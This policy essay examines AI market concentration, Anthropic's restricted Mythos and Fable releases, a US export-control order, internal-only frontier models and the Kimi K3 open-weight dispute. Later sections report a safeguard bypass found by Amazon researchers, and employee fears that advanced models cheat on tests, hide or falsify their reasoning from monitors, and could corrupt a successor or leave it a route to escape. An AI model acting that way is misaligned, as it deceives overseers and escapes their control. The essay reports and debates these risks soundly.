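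Concentrated power also need not end in catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step from an initial harm to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. People who hand important decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement later. Hadshar likewise points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so someone who seized one would still be far from controlling them all. This is a good reply to claims about permanent control of the world, but it is less reassuring for the citizens of a seized country, who would live under a dictator even if he controlled no other country.

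The objections are strongest while people still do most of the work of government and war. While armies still rely on human soldiers, a legislature can forbid any one person from commanding a large automated force and expect those soldiers to enforce the ban. Once such a force exists, a ban would take power away from its commander, who could use the force to resist.

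## Whether the market for AI models concentrates by itself

A company's technical lead is much less dangerous if its rivals soon catch up. Other AI developers have matched each new level of ability within months, without any policy to help them, and the price of using it has then dropped quickly. But a few companies still control the newest models and the computers that run them, and automated AI research could make catching up harder.

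### The price of a given ability

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The estimate is based on the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years, on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could get 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold drop, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much steeper than the average.

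The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by a factor of about 75 a year, and two years later it falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for an ability nobody else sells, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other methods give very different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 advertised prices from 86 providers, adjusted them for model quality, and found that they only halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models work through a problem at length before answering and so use more tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. Leaving out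 benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's figure by two-thirds.

These results probably conflict less than they appear to. Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so its figure applies to customers who switch whenever a cheaper model is good enough. Customers who always buy the latest model may save nothing. Part of the fall in prices could also be temporary. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, in effect paying part of their customers' bills.

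Suppose analysing the documents in a lawsuit costs $1,000 with today's best model. If prices fall at Epoch AI's average rate, the same analysis will cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two years, so a small law firm that could never justify the original price will easily afford it.

By then, however, its opponent can buy a better model. If $1 million is at stake and the newest model raises the opponent's chance of winning by one percentage point, that model is worth $10,000 to the opponent, so paying $1,000 for it makes sense. The small firm may lose more often than before even though its work has improved. A person who wants a manual translated has no opponent, so the $6 model is all she needs. Falling prices help people much more with jobs like hers than with lawsuits, elections or wage negotiations, where the result depends on what the other side has.

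Falling prices do not especially favour open-weight models, because frontier companies also keep cutting the cost of running a model of any given quality (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

### How far behind the followers are

At the start of December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on a common index. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

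The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier has no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 last summer. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three.

A follower with a three-month lag has reached the level the leader had three months ago. It may need much longer than three months to reach the leader's current level if progress has become harder or the leader has sped up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives an example from this year, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model already scored 60.

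The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks.

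The two estimates measure the gap differently, so they do not show that it widened again between July and October. AISI measures the lag up to the day an open-weight model is released. Epoch AI measured it up to October, though GLM-5.3 had been available since August at the latest. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3's lag would be under six months.

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, an open-weight model that matches it three months after release is seven months behind what the company's own staff had. The seven-month gap is the relevant one for concerns about a small group having better AI than everybody else, while the three-month gap is enough for a customer choosing between products.

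Benchmarks may also overstate how close open-weight models are to the leading closed ones. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Customers seem to partly agree. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for others, was processing 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

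### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes down every street. AI development is partly like this, since a developer pays for training once however many customers it has. The sums are growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

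But AI developers differ from water companies in two ways. A developer needs chips and electricity for every request it answers, so a large part of its costs grows with its sales, and a bigger company has less of an advantage than one would expect from the cost of training alone. A model's lead also lasts only months, while water pipes last for decades. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep an advantage at any fixed level of ability, and has to keep building better models or offer something else, such as a product that works well with its customers' other software.

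Matching a leading model is also much cheaper than building it first. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, which came out five and a half months earlier and scored almost the same, took about 7 × 10²⁵, or eleven times as many. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but it would have to be far too high to change the conclusion. Companies that are behind can read published research, train their models on the outputs of other models (called distillation), and hire people who already know what works. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

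The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that accepts its Claude app's offer to speed up its internet connection. A team of agents running on Claude, GPT-7 and a cheap open model then starts on the job. The article also proposes companies that AI agents would run and people would own. Each would hold its own money and compute, and better-organised companies would outcompete the others. Such an economy needs both several suppliers of capable models and compute that newcomers can afford. So far, there is stronger evidence for the range of suppliers than for affordable compute.

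Concentration is strongest in compute. Of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Yet Chinese developers are only about three months behind. A shortage of chips has evidently not stopped them from building good models, but it does limit how many customers they can serve and how many agents they can run at once.

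Having many users may also give a developer an advantage, because it can see which answers they accept or correct and train its next model accordingly. Google's search engine, which still has over 85% of its market, benefited from similar feedback. But AI customers can easily send the same request to another model and compare the results, so the feedback does little to keep them unless it makes the model noticeably better. The advantage would be stronger for an assistant that had learned a company's files and habits over several years, because the customer would lose that knowledge by switching.

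### Scarcity that owners maintain

In *From human capital to asset ownership*, the sociologist Gerbrand Tholen (2026) argues that the gains from AI flow to a few providers of cloud platforms, proprietary models and chips, even though workers and firms can choose among many AI tools. In this account, the tools depend on those providers, which are expensive to leave, so the number of competing models does not show where the money goes. Tholen describes AI as an asset that earns rent, meaning income from controlling access to something scarce. The scarcity is "constructed", meaning that owners maintain it through legal, technical and organisational means. For example, a developer maintains scarcity when it keeps its weights secret and sells access by the token, because copying the weights would cost almost nothing.

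Tholen's theory fits closed models less well than it did a few years ago, because a company that withholds its weights still cannot stop a rival from selling something nearly as good three months later. The theory fits cloud platforms better, because moving a large business from one to another is slow and expensive. Chips are scarce mainly because they are extremely hard to make, not because anyone constructed the scarcity. Tholen also reports an objection from Marxist economists, who argue that real rent should appear as persistently above-average profits and that even the leading technology companies don't earn them. He replies that his claim is about how owners earn their income, not how much they earn. That reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to check.

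His more important point is about workers. A graduate's bargaining power has rested on knowing things few others know. If her employer can buy similar knowledge cheaply, she loses that power whichever company sells it, and competition between sellers weakens her position further by lowering the price. A policy of spreading capable models widely could therefore weaken the AI companies and also cut the pay of the people it was meant to help.

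A financial crash could also concentrate the market. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a collapse like those in the railway industry, unless regulators act first. Many American railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1893, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems. The parallel is reasonable because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other profitable businesses and could buy chips, data centres and whole companies at low prices while developers that depend on investors ran out of cash. Open-weight models already released would remain available after a crash, but people might wait a long time for a better one because training it would require funding.

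### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the structure of the market as an open question that depends on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. It combines the possible answers into four scenarios.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Does building one take enormous capital? | Who gains most from AI models |
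|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Companies that make applications or already reach customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | No | Companies with private data and experience in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | Yes | A handful of giant companies |

Gahntz is a fellow at Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, and he writes with European policy in mind. But his scheme does not depend on his preferences, and it helps identify what to watch.

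How much extra customers pay for the newest model and how often they switch would help show whether models are interchangeable. The evidence is mixed. In October, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of each other on Epoch AI's general index, and the steep early fall in prices suggests that nobody can charge a premium for long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. But many customers still pay for the leader, and most would presumably take the discount if they thought those three points unimportant.

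The cost of building a competitive model depends on how far it can lag behind the newest one. A company that wants to be first has to match budgets that are growing three- or fourfold every year. A company willing to be three or four months late needs far less, as Kimi K2.5 shows. If customers accept that delay, the market moves towards Generic AI, but if they insist on the newest model, it stays with companies that can spend tens of billions of dollars a year. In Specialized Frontiers, one company's model would be clearly best at law and another's at chemistry, because each had data that the others could not get.

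At the end of 2026, the market most closely matches the Brent Crude AI scenario. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and very few can afford to stay at the frontier. This scenario is bad for some of those companies if, as Gahntz argues, only the Big AI scenario would justify the leading developers' enormous valuations.

The companies that provide chips and computing capacity win in all four scenarios. Competition among developers can therefore give nearly everyone access to good models without making ownership any less concentrated.

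### Whether a lead of months could last

The argument so far depends on followers being able to keep up with the pace of research. Automating AI research could make that harder, because the company with the best model would also have the best automated researcher.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when it automates its research, which then runs ten times as fast. By the time B does the same, A has made as much progress as would previously have taken 30 months. B then speeds up too, and may keep reaching each milestone three months after A. But AI now improves much more in three months, so A's customers, or its chief executive, have AI that is far better than B's.

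What happens next depends on whether research gets harder as it advances, which Restrepo's β measures. If good ideas become scarce, or if experiments have to wait for chips, A slows down first and B closes most of the gap. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the difference in ability keeps growing even though the delay is still three months. A could also lengthen the delay by no longer selling its best model, so that imitators have no outputs to learn from, or by spending its income on chips that B needs.

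The public record shows little sign of a runaway lead. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude took on much more of the company's research between February and August, but the lag of the best open-weight models stayed within the range it has had since 2024. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If having a lead already helped companies extend it, closed models should be pulling away. However, Mozilla has an interest in that result, and a model that leads a quarter of the research under human supervision is still far from doing all of it, so this evidence doesn't rule out a runaway lead later.

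The public record also leaves out developers' best internal models, which would matter most. Only the developers can compare these models with what everyone else has, and a company whose lead had started to grow would have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Outsiders might first notice when the company stopped selling its best model, but it could also do that for safety reasons.

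## Who was allowed to use Anthropic's strongest models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, off the market, citing safety. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. An attacker can use that ability to break into a hospital's computers, but the hospital can also use it to find and fix the flaws first.

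Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some of the software flaws the model had already found. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone undetected for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all such flaws without human guidance, so a person with access to it would not need to be an expert to find them.

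### About fifty organisations

Anthropic chose who got the model. Its eleven launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; Cisco, which makes network equipment; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Just over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. In return, partners were to use the model for defence and, as far as they could, share what they learned with each other.

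Cost, as well as danger, may have been a reason for keeping the group small. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was very expensive to run and that the company wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

The partners were supposed to get a head start, searching for flaws with a tool that most attackers lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The forecast was reasonable, since Epoch AI later found that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity.

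Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Fixes came more slowly in open-source software, which many companies depend on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

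That figure makes the project look worse than it was, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some unannounced repairs. But business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were repairing their own code, which is quicker, and Anthropic does not say how serious those flaws were. Even so, the comparison suggests the head start most helped organisations with enough staff to make the repairs.

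Everyone else had to wait for the partners to repair the software they used. On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had included few power, water, healthcare or communications organisations. It invited about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. It estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring organisations whose failure would affect the most people is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives low priority to a small country's tax office. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which is about a thousand or more times the number it had invited.

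### On sale for three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and offered Claude Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored conversations with Fable 5 and blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, accepting that this would frustrate customers, so that it could offer them the model's other abilities.

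The government had already had a chance to examine Fable 5. A week earlier, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had ruled out compulsory licences. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an administration official told Axios the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both accounts could be true if the company dealt with several government offices, since none of them could block a release under a voluntary scheme.

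At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

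### Whether answering a question is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, which under American export law lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he cited two legal provisions. One covers exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on new technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

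The order also relied on the concept of a "deemed export". If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to her home country. But a foreigner who uses Fable 5 does not receive the technology in any ordinary sense, because she gets only answers to her questions while the weights stay in a data centre. As the Harvard essay points out, the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that having access to a technology does not by itself count as receiving it.

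The department's best reply would be that foreigners could copy the model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay disputes this because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the government's legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

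Whatever a court might have decided, the order was much broader than the danger it cited. The first provision concerns military intelligence services in a few countries, but the order also applied to ordinary civilians, such as a nurse in Toronto.

### A disputed danger

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's stated reason was that intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. His letter did not explain how. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

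Anthropic considered this a minor problem. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon report gave no reason to think that the order would deny Chinese intelligence anything it could not get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in the outcome of these tests. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, few of whom probably wanted to help hackers, also asked the government to lift the order.

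Officials still had some reason to be cautious. Anthropic itself says that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that somebody will probably find a bypass one day that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials who have just heard about a new bypass cannot know straight away whether it is that serious. A suspension of a few days while experts checked would have been easy to defend. But this order applied "until further notice", and the letter did not set out what Anthropic would have to prove.

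Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop dangerous releases. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall.

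The actual process involved very few people. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Back on the government's terms

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, so its earlier return suggests that the government cared more about who was using the model than about what it could do.

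| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | Not yet released |
| 9 June | A small number of partners (Mythos 5) | The public |
| 12 June | No customers (Mythos 5) | No customers |
| 26 June | American organisations on the government's list (Mythos 5) | No customers |
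| 1 July | The same organisations, with talks about adding others | The public |

The government lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the model slightly less useful.

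Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to warn them quickly about serious bypasses and misuse. It would assign staff and compute to joint research and help write a voluntary safety standard for the industry. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter in which Lutnick lifted the order. He reserved the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the company's cooperation with the government was now only formally voluntary.

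Officials evidently had a wider worry about powerful models when they issued the order, even if it looks like revenge for Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on military use. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration, delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of approved partners. Officials treated Anthropic more harshly, however, and CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that the company was already in court against the same administration.

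### What customers lost at home and abroad

Customers went without Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and most could manage with Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) exaggerates when it says that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that vanished overnight. But if the government had given the same order a year later, companies might already have redesigned whole departments around the model and dismissed the people who used to do the work.

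Security teams had more to lose, because the Glasswing partners could no longer use Mythos 5. They could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, since the order did not name it. Partners outside the United States waited longest to regain access. Anthropic had just extended the project to more than 15 countries, and when the order ended, it was still discussing with the American government when its foreign partners could use Mythos 5 again.

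Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. This may have helped shorten the ban, since American businesses had as much reason to complain as anyone else. Members of Congress also questioned the new use of export controls in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). If AI companies start checking their customers' nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, who can't vote in the United States, and American customers would hardly notice.

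In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) rejects the idea that the US government deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. He is probably right, since the government cut off its own citizens' access too. But a German hospital that relies on an American model has the same problem whether the order is malicious, mistaken or aimed at somebody else. A second supplier would have been little help in June if the hospital wanted the newest model, because OpenAI's was restricted as well. Kohli concludes that countries need AI of their own. An open-weight model that the hospital ran itself would at least keep working.

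When Anthropic restricted access in April, it explained its reasons, named its main partners and said what would have to change before it released such a model to everyone. The June restriction came in a private letter from Lutnick that gave almost no reasons. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions like these. Neither restriction gave the people it excluded any way to appeal. Elected officials who withdraw a model can at least claim to act for the public, whereas a company answers to its owners.

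Anthropic has since opened access to its most capable models slightly. In October, it set up three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic still decides whether to accept them.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also avoid deciding who gets a new model by not releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in August for programming and generating data. They noticed an improvement on many tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to sell. It also said it was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure how much its models were improving.

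By November, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with all their future frontier models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Under one proposal, the companies would keep frontier models internal, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

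The employees' fears come partly from how developers train models. A model earns rewards for passing tests, and as it becomes more capable, it gets better at cheating on them, sometimes by getting around its safety rules. Developers used to catch much of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If a company cannot control such a model in its own tests, it has little basis for promising that millions of customers can use it safely. Some of those customers would try to misuse it, whereas inside the company fewer people use the model and the company knows who they are.

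OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. Some employees doubted that executives would keep putting safety ahead of profit.

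Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, takes the spokesperson's point much further, arguing that a company that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor. An untrustworthy model doing AI research could corrupt its successor's training or leave the successor a way to escape, and the successor would be more capable. Patel compares keeping such a model inside the company to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby because the dog might bite someone in the park.

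Patel's argument works well against the fear that a model will deceive the people in charge of it, but less well against the fear of misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and still help a terrorist who got past its safeguards. Patel replies that monitoring too weak to catch the terrorist would also miss a model misbehaving in the data centre. That is often true, but a company can watch its own researchers far more closely than it can watch millions of strangers.

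He also worries about power. If the best models stayed inside, a few thousand employees would have AI workers that nobody else could hire at any price, and their chief executive would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues consider a route to a coup. Insiders can already use more AI than customers can. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, compares a research run at Anthropic, in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, with the limit for a customer on a $200-a-month plan, which he puts at about 3 million tokens in the same time. A rich customer can close that gap by paying more, but could not buy access to a model that the company kept for itself.

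Patel expects companies to hold back more of their best models as AI research speeds up. Preparing a model for the public takes months of work on safeguards, legal questions and skills such as designing slides, none of which helps the company build the next model. For now, companies are under strong pressure to release their models, because a company with a computing bill of almost $10 billion a quarter needs something to sell. That pressure would weaken if investors came to believe the first company to reach much more powerful AI would earn far more than it could by selling today's models.

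To prevent this, Patel would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Developers could still add safeguards before release, and could make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. If they could not make a model safe enough to release, they would have to develop the next one without using it.

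## The dispute over open-weight models after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after Fable 5 went back on sale, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot promised to let anyone download the weights by 27 July, after which no company or government would be able to recall the model. The company admitted in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it ranked fourth in the world on a general index of AI ability, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

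In June, a single letter from the commerce secretary had ended everyone's access to Fable 5. The American government could not do the same with K3, so officials began to discuss how to keep Americans from using it.

### From a proposed ban to chip controls

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), a source close to the administration described these as short of outright bans but expected them to scare American companies away from Chinese models.

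Officials worried about cyberattacks and losing America's lead, and they also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, said the company had trained K3 by distilling Fable. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

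Outsiders can't easily judge the accusation about Fable. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about eighteen days when Moonshot announced K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it can hardly have built the whole model on them. Watermarks would show that text from American models got into the training data of some Chinese systems, but not how much of K3's ability came from that text or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose. Moonshot could have collected it by accident, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

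The proposals met strong opposition in the United States because many American companies already used Chinese models. A group of 179 start-ups warned that restrictions would be a "tax on intelligence" (TechCentral.ie's *US v China*). David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief and still an outside adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to get rid of their competition. The administration then changed course and focused on making American models more competitive. Its voluntary framework for testing new models left out open models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

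In November, the government restricted access to computing power instead. American law already banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify their users, and exporters need further licences to sell chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)).

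Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The chip rule does not affect existing access to K3, but it could delay K3's successors. A university in Brazil that relies on Chinese open models would also have to wait, though it had no say in the decision.

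### The industry letter

On 24 July, while officials were still arguing, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and do not mention China. They make five claims, about access, competition, customers' control, transparency and defence against attacks. The last needs more evidence than the others and is discussed below.

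They argue first that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one or paying frontier prices. This is largely true of K3. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens generated, about an eighth of what Anthropic charged its partners for Mythos Preview in April. An organisation with enough chips can also run the model itself without paying Moonshot.

Moonshot has kept some control, though. Its licence for K3 requires a business that sells access to AI models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. Internal use is exempt, so a bank with its own data centre can run K3 without an agreement, but a small firm that rents the model from a large host relies on the host's agreement with Moonshot. An American ban on such agreements would have hurt the small firm much more than the bank.

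The signatories' second claim is that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Open models do push prices down, and Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a programming company that signed the letter, welcomed the pressure from Chinese models for that reason. But low prices share the gains only with customers. Every copy of K3 still runs on chips that somebody owns, and cheaper models can increase demand for those chips. The claim also fits oddly with the letter's title, because most of the competition from open models comes from China.

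The claim about control is stronger. A company that runs an open model can keep its data on its own systems, adapt the model to its work and avoid losing access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes using open models for privileged documents that must stay on the premises, and for work where a court or regulator may want to know which system produced a result. But holding the weights does not guarantee that the model will behave well. Moonshot itself warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

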